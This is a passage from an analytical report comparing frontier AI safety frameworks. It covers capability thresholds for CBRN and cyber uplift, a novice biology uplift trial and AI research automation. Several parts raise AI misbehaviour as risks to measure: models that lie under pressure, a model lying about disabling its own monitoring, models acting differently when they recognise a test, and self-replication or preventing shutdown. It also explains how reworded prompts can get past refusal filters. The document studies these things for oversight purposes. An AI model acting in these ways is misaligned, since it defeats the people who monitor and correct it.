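- Once a model can automate AI research, the recommended argument has to cover any catastrophic harm that users might cause with it, presumably including cyberattacks.

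None of these provides a cyber threshold. A released model that was exceptional at hacking but mediocre at AI research could help criminals attack hospitals or power grids without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's table. OpenAI rated such abilities Critical in September 2026. Anthropic may well have safeguards against this kind of misuse under its other policies, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify when they would have to become stronger.

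### How version 3.3 redefined the novel-weapons threshold

Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In the changelog, Anthropic says only that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". The table compares the new wording with the previous two definitions.

| | 2.1 and 2.2 (CBRN-4) | 3.0 to 3.2 | 3.3 and 3.4 |
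|---|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | A moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| What the model adds | Brings a team with entry-level PhD skills close to the level of a world-class state programme | The ability to "significantly help" | Does what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
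| Stages covered | Not stated | Obtaining or creating a weapon, and using it | Everything from design to use |
| Baseline | Not stated in the entry | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Size of harm | Not stated | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Unlike the old wording, the new wording gives a reason for the threshold. Anthropic now identifies scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing such weapons, so a model becomes dangerous when it can replace that expertise. The threshold is therefore set at the step in the harm pathway that Anthropic considers hardest. Anthropic has also brought back an idea from CBRN-4, in which a team of new PhDs reaches a level that only the world's best could otherwise reach. Version 3.0 had replaced this with the much vaguer "significantly help".

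The fixed baseline is another improvement, because it guards against the risk creep described earlier, which the version 3.0 wording did not.

Two of the changes move the threshold, in opposite directions. A model now has to contribute more to cross it, but the potential harm can be smaller. Four hypothetical models illustrate the effect.

| What the model does for a well-resourced team | Potential harm | Under 3.0 to 3.2 | Under 3.3 and 3.4 |
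|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its work much faster, but the team still needs a leading specialist | Far beyond COVID-19 | Crosses | Does not cross |
| Replaces the specialist at one stage only | Far beyond COVID-19 | Probably crosses | Does not cross |
| Replaces the specialist from start to finish | Similar to COVID-19 | Does not cross | Crosses |
| Replaces the specialist from start to finish | Far beyond COVID-19 | Crosses | Crosses |

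Three of these four models would change category under the new wording, so ConductAtlas's label, "Threshold Clarification", understates the change. Developers will probably build models that greatly assist a specialist before they build models that can replace one. For the next few models, the new wording is therefore more likely to delay crossing the threshold than to hasten it.

The revision may still have followed the way Anthropic was already judging its models. Anthropic had concluded under the earlier wording that Claude Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, the model favoured complicated plans over practical ones, was weak at work that needed a new approach, and could not distinguish workable ideas from unworkable ones well enough to "substitute for domain expertise". The old definition did not mention substitution,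 so if the summary reflects Anthropic's own reasoning, the company was asking whether a model could replace an expert before that became the official test.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise worked on a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and realistic enough to carry out. On this evidence, Mythos Preview would also have stayed below the threshold under the new wording.

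A change of category would also have mattered more under version 2.2, because Anthropic then expected models at CBRN-4 to need ASL-4 safeguards. Now, if a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses, and to working with policymakers. RAND's level 4 is only a recommendation. Version 3.4 left the novel-weapons threshold unchanged, but revised the one for automated AI research and made several changes to the rules for risk reports.

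### Whether the rewrite weakened the policy

In version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0. GovAI considers this the most worrying change, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A pause under the old commitment would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. GovAI doubts that admitting to unacceptable risk in a risk report, while still justifying a release, would have the same effect.

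The promise always had an exception, however. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and malicious competitor was close to causing a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 made this exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

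The best argument for the rewrite is that Anthropic can more easily admit that a dangerous scenario has become realistic when doing so has less drastic consequences. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI points out that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk. After weighing this against the lost promise, GovAI's reviewers moved from a rather negative view of version 3.0 to a more positive one. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold.

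Anthropic still has a reason to be slow in declaring that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If a model crosses it, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. Crossing the threshold can also trigger a mandatory outside review. Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February, in versions 3.1 and 3.4.

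The policy makes no such promise for the weapons and sabotage thresholds. Since version 3.1, it has stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. But if a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold, the policy would not require Anthropic to delay the model's release once the promised protections were in place.

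## Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and other developers

Other developers' safety frameworks vary more in form than those of the four companies described so far. Microsoft and Amazon set capability thresholds, much as OpenAI does. In 2025, xAI set limits on test scores, but it has since dropped those limits. NVIDIA calculates a number for each hazard.

### Capability thresholds at Microsoft and Amazon

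Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), dated February, is the second version of a document that first appeared a year earlier. Microsoft starts from five capabilities that it thinks could emerge in the short to medium term and threaten national security or public safety:

- helping someone develop and use CBRN weapons;
- helping someone carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks;
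- completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research;
- undermining human control;
- manipulating human behaviour or beliefs at scale.

Microsoft added the last two in 2026, in an update that followed new rules in the European Union, New York and California. It has no thresholds for them yet because it is still researching how to test for them. They are therefore closer to OpenAI's Research Categories than to its Tracked Categories, although Microsoft calls all five "tracked".

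Microsoft describes four levels, from low to critical, for each of the other three. Before it releases a model at the high or critical level, it has to add safeguards that bring the risk down to medium or lower. It promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot. Meta and Anthropic dropped explicit promises of this kind in 2026.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is undated, but the Frontier Model Forum listed it in mid-2025. Amazon sets one threshold each for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. It promises not to deploy a model above a threshold without adequate safeguards, but it does not promise to stop developing such a model.

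| | Microsoft: high | Microsoft: critical | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Low to medium skill | Low skill, or well-resourced experts | Moderate skill, such as an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking |
| What the model adds | Meaningful uplift in creating and conducting attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits | For the unskilled, meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major flaws; for experts, new strategies that work against hardened targets | Material uplift in discovering new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation |
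| Harm | High disruption or destruction, including of critical infrastructure | Not stated | Not stated |
| Baseline | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models | The same | Other publicly available research or tools |

Suppose a model helps a novice shut down a hospital's computers through a known flaw that the hospital had not patched. Microsoft could rate the model high, because the attack is highly disruptive and the attacker has little skill. The same model would not reach Amazon's threshold, which requires discovering new flaws.

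Microsoft's two levels also overlap. If the novice used the model to find a zero-day and shut down a power grid, the case would fit both descriptions. The choice of level matters because critical models require Microsoft's strongest security, which the company says still needs work.

Both companies measure uplift against what is currently available, so risk could increase gradually as that baseline rises. This is especially true at Microsoft, whose baseline includes open-weight models, which anyone can download.

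Microsoft's thresholds are based on what it calls risk models, which cover scenarios, threat actors, technical bottlenecks, and the likelihood and severity of the result. The framework does not include any of these risk models, but it does explain how Microsoft uses them. If an AI model cannot overcome a bottleneck, testers can rule out the scenario early and concentrate on the others.

Microsoft's first screening is less closely tied to these scenarios. It tests general abilities such as mathematical reasoning, planning and software engineering, and Microsoft examines a model for dangerous capabilities only if the model does well. The screening must use tests on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent. A model that was mediocre in general but specialised in hacking could therefore go unexamined. Microsoft intends to replace the screening with more direct tests as these improve.

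### xAI's limits on test scores

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published four versions of its framework. In three of them it relied on benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare models.

| Version | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Sample limits on four benchmarks | Sample limits on two benchmarks | Sample limits on lying and on values such as a preference for power |
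| August and December 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No numerical limit | The model is dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK |
| June 2026 | No numerical limit | No numerical limit | No numerical limit |

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) counted safeguards as adequate only if the model's test scores stayed within set limits. Models already on the market had exceeded several of the sample limits. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, the sample limit was 65 per cent and GPT-4 had scored 82.2 per cent. On a test of practical virology, the limit was 15 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent and the best model scored 35.4 per cent.

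A model with as much knowledge as these could meet the limits only if its safeguards made it refuse or fail. A low score could therefore mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards are blocking the answers. In the second case, someone who gets around the safeguards can still obtain the answers.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, replaced the sample figures with two fixed limits. xAI kept both in December, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), but changed its definition of a catastrophe. In August it focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted California's legal definition, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Both are far below OpenAI's standard for severe harm.

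xAI gave several reasons for concentrating on how its models behave. People can use a general-purpose model in more ways than a developer can foresee, and most of this use is private, so outsiders seldom see new kinds of abuse and report them. One behaviour can also affect several scenarios. Hacking skill, for example, makes cyberattacks more likely, but it could also help an AI system copy itself to other servers or prevent a shutdown. Finally, xAI wanted to measure safety transparently, and outsiders can run a public benchmark for themselves.

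These are good reasons to use benchmarks, but a developer still needs a scenario to decide which score is safe.

### What a score reveals without a scenario

xAI did have a threat model for biology. It described the stages of designing a weapon and worked with outside specialists to identify the steps at which its models must not help. Filters detect conversations about those steps and block the answers. xAI also wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and applied the limit of 1 in 20 to the restricted ones. Not all of xAI's benchmarks are therefore substitutes for a threat model.

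However, xAI did not explain how it derived the figure from the steps. Suppose the test has 100 restricted questions. One model answers four, all about the step attackers find hardest. Another answers ten, all on points any textbook covers. The first model passes and the second fails, although the first is more useful to an attacker.

The limit also does not account for repeated attempts. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of answering each time someone rewords a question, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in 50 attempts is 92 per cent (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one wording will often block the next, and xAI may suspend the account. But whether 1 in 20 is strict or lax depends on which answers an attacker needs and how often they can try, and xAI's threat model covers only which answers they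 need.

xAI gave no scenario for loss of control. It called such scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" and instead measured tendencies that might make them more likely. MASK, the only test for which it set a limit, compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Dishonesty is relevant to control because people cannot easily supervise a system that lies to them. But lying under pressure leads to a catastrophe only under further conditions, none of which MASK tests: the model must pursue an aim its developer did not intend, lie about it to the people in charge when they have no other way to find out, and be able to do great damage.

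A model with a lower dishonesty rate may not be safer. A model that lies in only 2 per cent of cases, always about whether it has switched off its own monitoring, would be more dangerous than one that lies in 45 per cent, always because a user pushed it to exaggerate a product's merits. Both would meet xAI's limit.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August version, puts the objection more strongly, saying that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That slightly overstates the case, because a model that lies readily is an unreliable source on its own conduct. Meta's limit on MASK appears to be even looser, but Meta combines the test with others and describes the control failures it is worried about, so a reader can at least judge how much the score contributes.

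xAI was open about some of these limits. It acknowledged that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that it had not yet found steps in a cyberattack that it could reliably block. For cyberattacks, it relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests. It justified this by citing outside assessments that placed their hacking ability below that of a human professional.

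### xAI's 2026 version

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, names no benchmark. It covers four fields: CBRN weapons, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI now has scenarios that set out the causes, possible harms and safeguards for its most significant risks, but it doesn't publish them. It also refers to "risk tiers" without defining any.

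The change may have improved xAI's internal work, because the framework now describes a process that runs from scenarios to tests and estimates of probability and severity. But the new version is less useful to readers, because it omits the limits and the list of biological steps that the 2025 version included. With the 2025 version, readers could object that 1 in 2 was a weak limit on dishonesty.

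In its cyber entry, xAI described its own models in December as weaker than human professionals. In June, it wrote that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful uplift in reconnaissance, writing exploits and planning operations. xAI now recognises a greater danger, but a reader cannot tell what level of ability would lead it to withhold a model.

### NVIDIA's hazard scores

NVIDIA, best known for its AI chips, also develops models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company would apply its general product assessment method to a frontier model. NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models at the time, in part because the paper reserves the term for models more advanced than any in existence.

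NVIDIA first grades a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and uses the highest of the three grades. A system that recognises objects for stock control in a shop gets a low grade, while one that recognises surgical instruments gets a higher one. A frontier model automatically gets a 5 because nobody has defined everything it can do. An independent committee must then approve a detailed assessment.

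In that assessment, staff score each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4. Each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher values for harms that last longer, start faster, or are harder to detect or predict. Possible scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

NVIDIA labels the first bracket "severity", but nothing in it measures the size of the harm. An accident can score the same whether it permanently blinds one person or a million. Meta and OpenAI also ask whether a harm is instantaneous or irremediable, but they pair this with a separate test of scale. Simkin and colleagues concede that an individual score offers little insight and say its value lies in comparing risks, but leaving out the size of the harm is most misleading in such comparisons.

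Their sample entry is for disinformation. The hazard scores 49 at first, and three controls reduce it to 5: blocking harmful prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model, and adding a hidden watermark to its output. No combination of the published values gives 49, and the closest is 48. One set of grades that fits the example is:

- before the controls: 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48
- after the controls: 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5

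On these grades, blocking prompts cuts the score by a factor of 4, and the other two controls together cut it by a factor of 2.4. The result therefore depends mainly on the claim that blocking makes a highly probable event very improbable. The entry is only a template, but it shows how readers can miss the most important assumption behind a precise-looking number.

NVIDIA lists four hazards for frontier models: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI do not list discrimination on that scale. NVIDIA starts from harms, as Meta does, but publishes no scenarios that lead to them. It plans to test models against "extreme but plausible scenarios", which it does not describe.

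### Frameworks from China and from smaller developers

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, share a framework. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply it to current models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They cover cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, according to AI45Lab's summary of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*. They test models in several realistic scenarios and propose safeguards for each area.

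Three of the five areas concern what an AI system might do by itself. Neither OpenAI nor Google sets a separate threshold for one of these, self-replication. The laboratory also tests a range of frontier models, whereas a company's framework mainly governs its own models.

METR, a nonprofit that specialises in evaluating AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes four from smaller developers:

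- Cohere, a Canadian company: *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*;
- G42, from the United Arab Emirates: *Frontier AI Safety Framework*;
- Magic, an American start-up: *AGI Readiness Policy*;
- Naver, a South Korean internet company: *AI Safety Framework*.

METR lists capability thresholds first among the elements that the twelve developers' frameworks share, so their use has spread well beyond the largest American companies.

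### Developers without a published framework

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Minimax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute promised a framework at the Seoul summit but had not published one by December 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. METR also listed no framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Any of these companies may have published one during 2026.

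Having a safety framework does not guarantee its quality. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded, based on xAI's own survey answers, that the company had substantially implemented its framework. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failing grades. The median score in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers, was 18 per cent.

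| Developer | Organising principle | Harms or dangerous abilities listed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Capabilities, with four risk levels for three of them | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, harmful manipulation | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Capabilities, with one threshold each | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Undated; published by mid-2025 |
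| xAI | Fields of risk, with tests of model behaviour | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | 30 June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Hazards, each with a score from 1 to 64 | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | August 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Areas of risk, with tests in realistic scenarios | Cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication | 15 February 2026 (report applying the framework) |

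## How each framework describes a biological attack by people with little training

Nearly all the frameworks include a threat in which people without specialist training use an AI model to make and use a known biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds compared six companies' frameworks and found slight variations on this threat in all of them. It reported full agreement only on the importance of measuring how much a model helps low-skilled actors, not how much it helps experts. Because the threat is so similar across frameworks, one can compare the wordings part by part and apply them all to the same evidence.

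### Six wordings side by side

The Amazon and Microsoft entries use the May 2025 wording that the Forum quotes. OpenAI's wording is from April 2025, Meta's and Google's from April 2026, and Anthropic's from July 2026.

| Framework and level | Threat actor | Required uplift | Baseline | Kind of weapon | Size of harm | Steps named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, CB 1 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | The model could "substantially contribute" | None in the entry; the "net new" criterion excludes general-purpose AI | Known, medium-impact, biological or chemical | Catastrophic, with no figure | Complex laboratory work; making a weak attack more damaging |
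| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create the weapon | Tools available in 2021 | Known, biological or chemical | None in the entry; the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Creation |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm | A world without generative AI | Any CBRN weapon | "Severe scale", with no figure | Development, preparation and execution |
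| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" | None | Non-novel, chemical or biological | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages", with no figure | Creating or obtaining, and deploying |
| Amazon | Anyone who is not a subject expert | "Material uplift" that enables reliable success | Other publicly available research or tools | Any CBRN weapon | None | Production and deployment |
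| Microsoft, high | People of medium skill, such as those with a science or engineering education | "Meaningful uplift" | None in the entry | Known CBRN weapons | None | Development and delivery |

Microsoft has a separate rule for low-skilled actors. A model that "significantly lowers the barriers" for them reaches the critical level.

### What the differences decide

Google describes attackers by their resources, while the other five companies describe them by skill or training. A trained virologist with little money therefore fits Google's description but not Amazon's or OpenAI's, and a wealthy amateur fits Amazon's but perhaps not Google's.

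The verbs matter more, because they set how much the model must help. Suppose that 10 in 100 amateur groups succeed without a model and 30 in 100 succeed with it. The model has tripled the success rate, so it is "a material factor" and contributes substantially by Meta's definition. But it does not uniquely enable success, because 10 groups manage without it. "Substantially contribute" is therefore a lower standard than "uniquely enable", which Meta used for its critical level in 2025. OpenAI's standard falls between the two, because the help must leave novices able to create the weapon. Amazon's is stricter than OpenAI's, because the attackers must also succeed reliably.

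The choice of baseline can greatly reduce the uplift calculated from the same result. Suppose 10 per cent of novices complete a task with no AI, 13 per cent with an older public model and 14 per cent with a new one. The new model's uplift is 1.4-fold compared with no AI, but only about 1.08-fold compared with the older model (14 ÷ 13). Google and OpenAI would use the larger figure. Amazon could use the smaller one, because the older model is a publicly available tool. Microsoft could too, because its 2026 framework includes open-weight models in the baseline. Meta could use either, because its "net new" criterion and its uplift studies have different baselines.

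Anthropic's description used to be more precise. Its October 2024 wording, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes, used the 2023 baseline and assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. The current entry, unchanged since version 3.0, includes neither the baseline nor these assumptions. In May 2026, Anthropic added a fixed baseline to its novel-weapons threshold but not to its known-weapons threshold.

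Whether a framework joins the steps of an attack with "and" or "or" also affects what it covers. In 2024, Anthropic's threshold covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so help with one step was enough. The threshold now requires the model to help people create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. Amazon and Microsoft also join production and use with "and". Read strictly, none of the three companies' current thresholds covers a model that helps with only one of the two steps.

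The frameworks differ most on the size of the harm. Amazon's and Microsoft's set no minimum harm, so they would cover a chemical attack that killed 200 people. Under Google's, the attack might belong at the lower, tracked level. It would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although OpenAI's threshold mentions only "known biological or chemical threats". Anthropic's framework would probably exclude it because its standard for a catastrophe is very high. Meta's wording is the hardest to apply because it requires a "medium-impact" weapon to produce a catastrophic outcome.

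### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a result to which all six wordings can be applied. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results.

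The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no scientific instruction. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together represent the laboratory work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have closed the gap. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. Because so few people finished, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

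Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model to use all the data at once. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

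The same model gives an estimated 1.32-fold improvement for completing all three core tasks. Multiplying the 1.42-fold figure across the tasks would wrongly suggest a 2.9-fold improvement (1.42^3 ≈ 2.86).

AI may have helped so little because the participants could not use it well. Two in five never uploaded an image to the models, and those who used AI more were not measurably better at growing cells. The models also often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

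The trial covers only part of the pathway. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and no task dealt with using a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers of all the models tested, was one of two funders and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance, so the Forum's involvement is not a strong reason to distrust the result.

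The age of the models is a better reason for caution. The AI group started with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. All three companies have since released more capable models, including Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Mythos Preview. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Anthropic's later uplift trial with Mythos Preview does not update the result, because it tested trained biologists' plans rather than novices' laboratory work.

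### The same result under each wording

Applying the frameworks' wordings to this one result shows where they lead to different answers, although no developer would decide based on a single trial, and the Frontier Model Forum advises using several kinds of evidence together. The table also includes Meta's 2025 standard for comparison.

| Wording | Did the mid-2025 models reach it? | What decides the answer |
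|---|---|---|
| Amazon: "reliably produce and deploy" | No | Only 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks with AI |
| Meta, 2025 critical level: "uniquely enable" | No | Five people completed them without AI |
| OpenAI, High: "enables them to create" | Probably not | AI did not visibly increase the number who finished, but the trial could have missed a real effect |
| Meta, CB 1: "substantially contribute" | No answer | Meta does not say how large a "material factor" must be |
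| Anthropic: "significantly help" | No answer | Anthropic does not quantify "significantly" or state a baseline |
| Microsoft, high: "meaningful uplift" | No answer | Microsoft does not quantify "meaningful" |
| Google: "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No answer | The trial measured success at tasks, not harm |

The trial does not show that a model crossed the threshold under any of these wordings. Whether it shows that the models stayed below the threshold depends on the wording. If the attacker has to finish the work, the low completion rates suggest that the models stayed below. If the model only has to help, the answer depends on whether a 1.4-fold improvement is enough.

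If Anthropic defined significant help as tripling the chance of success, the models would probably have been below the threshold, because the upper end of the interval is 2.62. If it meant doubling the chance, or increasing it by half, the trial could not show whether the models had reached the threshold. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but Anthropic would still have to choose which figure to use.

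A model reaches critical, Microsoft's most serious rating, if it significantly lowers the barriers for low-skilled people. Hong and colleagues found signs that AI lowered the barriers to starting the tasks, so their trial provides some support for that rating, even though it found no increase in the number of people who completed the work.

Google's baseline fits the trial best, because the internet group had no generative AI. But applying Google's framework also requires a scenario and an amount of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 0.1 per cent without AI, and that AI multiplies this chance by the same factor as the chance of success at a typical task. At the estimate of 1.42, AI would add about four expected deaths a year. At the ends of the interval, the change would range from about three fewer deaths to 16 more. Google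 does not say whether any of these figures would count as severe.

Amazon's and Microsoft's baselines can include AI models that are already public, so the internet group had too few tools for either company's comparison. Giving the group such models would probably have narrowed the difference between the groups. Amazon's answer would therefore still be "no", and Microsoft would have less reason to call the uplift meaningful.

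The trial also measured what ordinary novices achieved after a four-hour course on AI, whereas Meta wants to know the upper limit of the risk. A determined attacker might practise for months or use software built to improve the model's performance, so Meta could reasonably treat the 1.4-fold estimate as too low for its purposes, even for the models tested.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on whether the developer must show that a model is safe or wait for proof that it is dangerous. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that its models were far enough below the threshold. This trial would not have shown that, so the stricter safeguards would have applied, whereas a company that waited for proof of danger would not have acted. Anthropic had first adopted such safeguards in May 2025, the month before the trial began.

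### Whether the format changes the decision

In this case, the decision does not depend on whether a framework starts from outcomes or from capabilities. The trial is inconclusive under Meta's framework, which starts from outcomes, and under Anthropic's and Microsoft's, which set capability thresholds. Under Amazon's framework, which also sets a capability threshold, the answer is "no". Meta's 2025 critical standard and its current wording both start from outcomes, but they lead to different answers because Meta changed the verb.

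Outcome-led and capability-led developers also end up measuring similar things. For CB 1, Meta lists four enabling capabilities:

- graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry;
- PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality;
- the ability to explain technical information to non-experts;
- knowledge of how to make an attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

All four concern what a model knows or can explain. Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their high scores on tests of biological knowledge, but most participants still failed. A developer that relied on such scores would probably have overestimated how much these models helped novices in the laboratory, whichever format its framework used.

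One of Meta's earlier scenarios was much closer to what the trial measured. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum quoted a CB 1 scenario in which small cells "can consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols. The trial's completion rate of 5.2 per cent is clearly too low to meet that description. A laboratory trial could test this scenario directly, but Meta's 2026 list no longer includes it.

The format could still affect which dangers a developer looks for. A model might give no useful laboratory help but make a crude attack much more damaging. Such a model would fit Meta's second CB 1 scenario, and it could reach Google's level if the additional harm were large enough. It would not meet OpenAI's threshold, which covers only the creation of a weapon, or Anthropic's, Amazon's or Microsoft's thresholds if they are read strictly. Meta and Google start from the harm and work backward, which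 may explain why their wording covers this case. The trial cannot test that advantage, because the trial concerns a stage of the pathway that all six companies had already identified.

### How much of the pathway each wording makes public

Each company publishes a different part of the pathway:

- Meta is the only one of the six to publish scenarios for this threat, each one sentence long and without the detailed steps.
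- OpenAI gives the most complete set of reference points: a type of attacker, a baseline year and figures for severe harm. But its threshold names only one stage, creation.
- Google gives a clear baseline but does not describe its "reference scenarios".
- Anthropic describes the attackers' education and names the main stages, but leaves further detail to its risk reports.
- Amazon is alone in describing the form of the help, which it calls "expert-level, interactive instruction".
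- Microsoft relates the attacker's skill to the novelty of the weapon, but does not describe an attack.

The Forum's list of tasks to test is more detailed than most of these entries. It includes assessing ideas, acquiring materials and equipment, troubleshooting protocols and releasing the weapon.

None of the six thresholds indicates how likely an attacker is to get past each obstacle, so a reader cannot convert the trial's result into a risk. Suppose half the groups that complete the laboratory work then carry out an attack, and AI raises success in the laboratory from 10 to 14 per cent. If only 1 group in 100 can obtain the materials, the chance that a group carries out an attack rises from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent. If half can, it rises from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent. The uplift is 1.4-fold in both cases, but the absolute increase in the chance of an attack is 50 times larger in the second.

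## AI research automation as an indirect harm

Most thresholds in safety frameworks concern models that could help someone do damage, such as a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Thresholds for AI research automation cover useful work, such as designing experiments, writing training code and improving a successor model. This work does no direct harm, but developers worry about what speeding up AI research could lead to. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon each set thresholds for research automation, Microsoft includes it in a wider threshold for autonomy, and Meta covers it in one of its loss-of-control scenarios.

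### How faster research could lead to harm

Developers describe five routes from faster research to harm, though no framework describes all of them fully.

| Route | Stated by | Implied by |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities arrive before safeguards | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google |
| Testing falls behind development | Meta, Anthropic | OpenAI |
| People lose oversight of AI systems | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google, Meta |
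| Someone steals a model that speeds up research | Google, Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Power shifts abruptly or concentrates in a few hands | Anthropic | Google |

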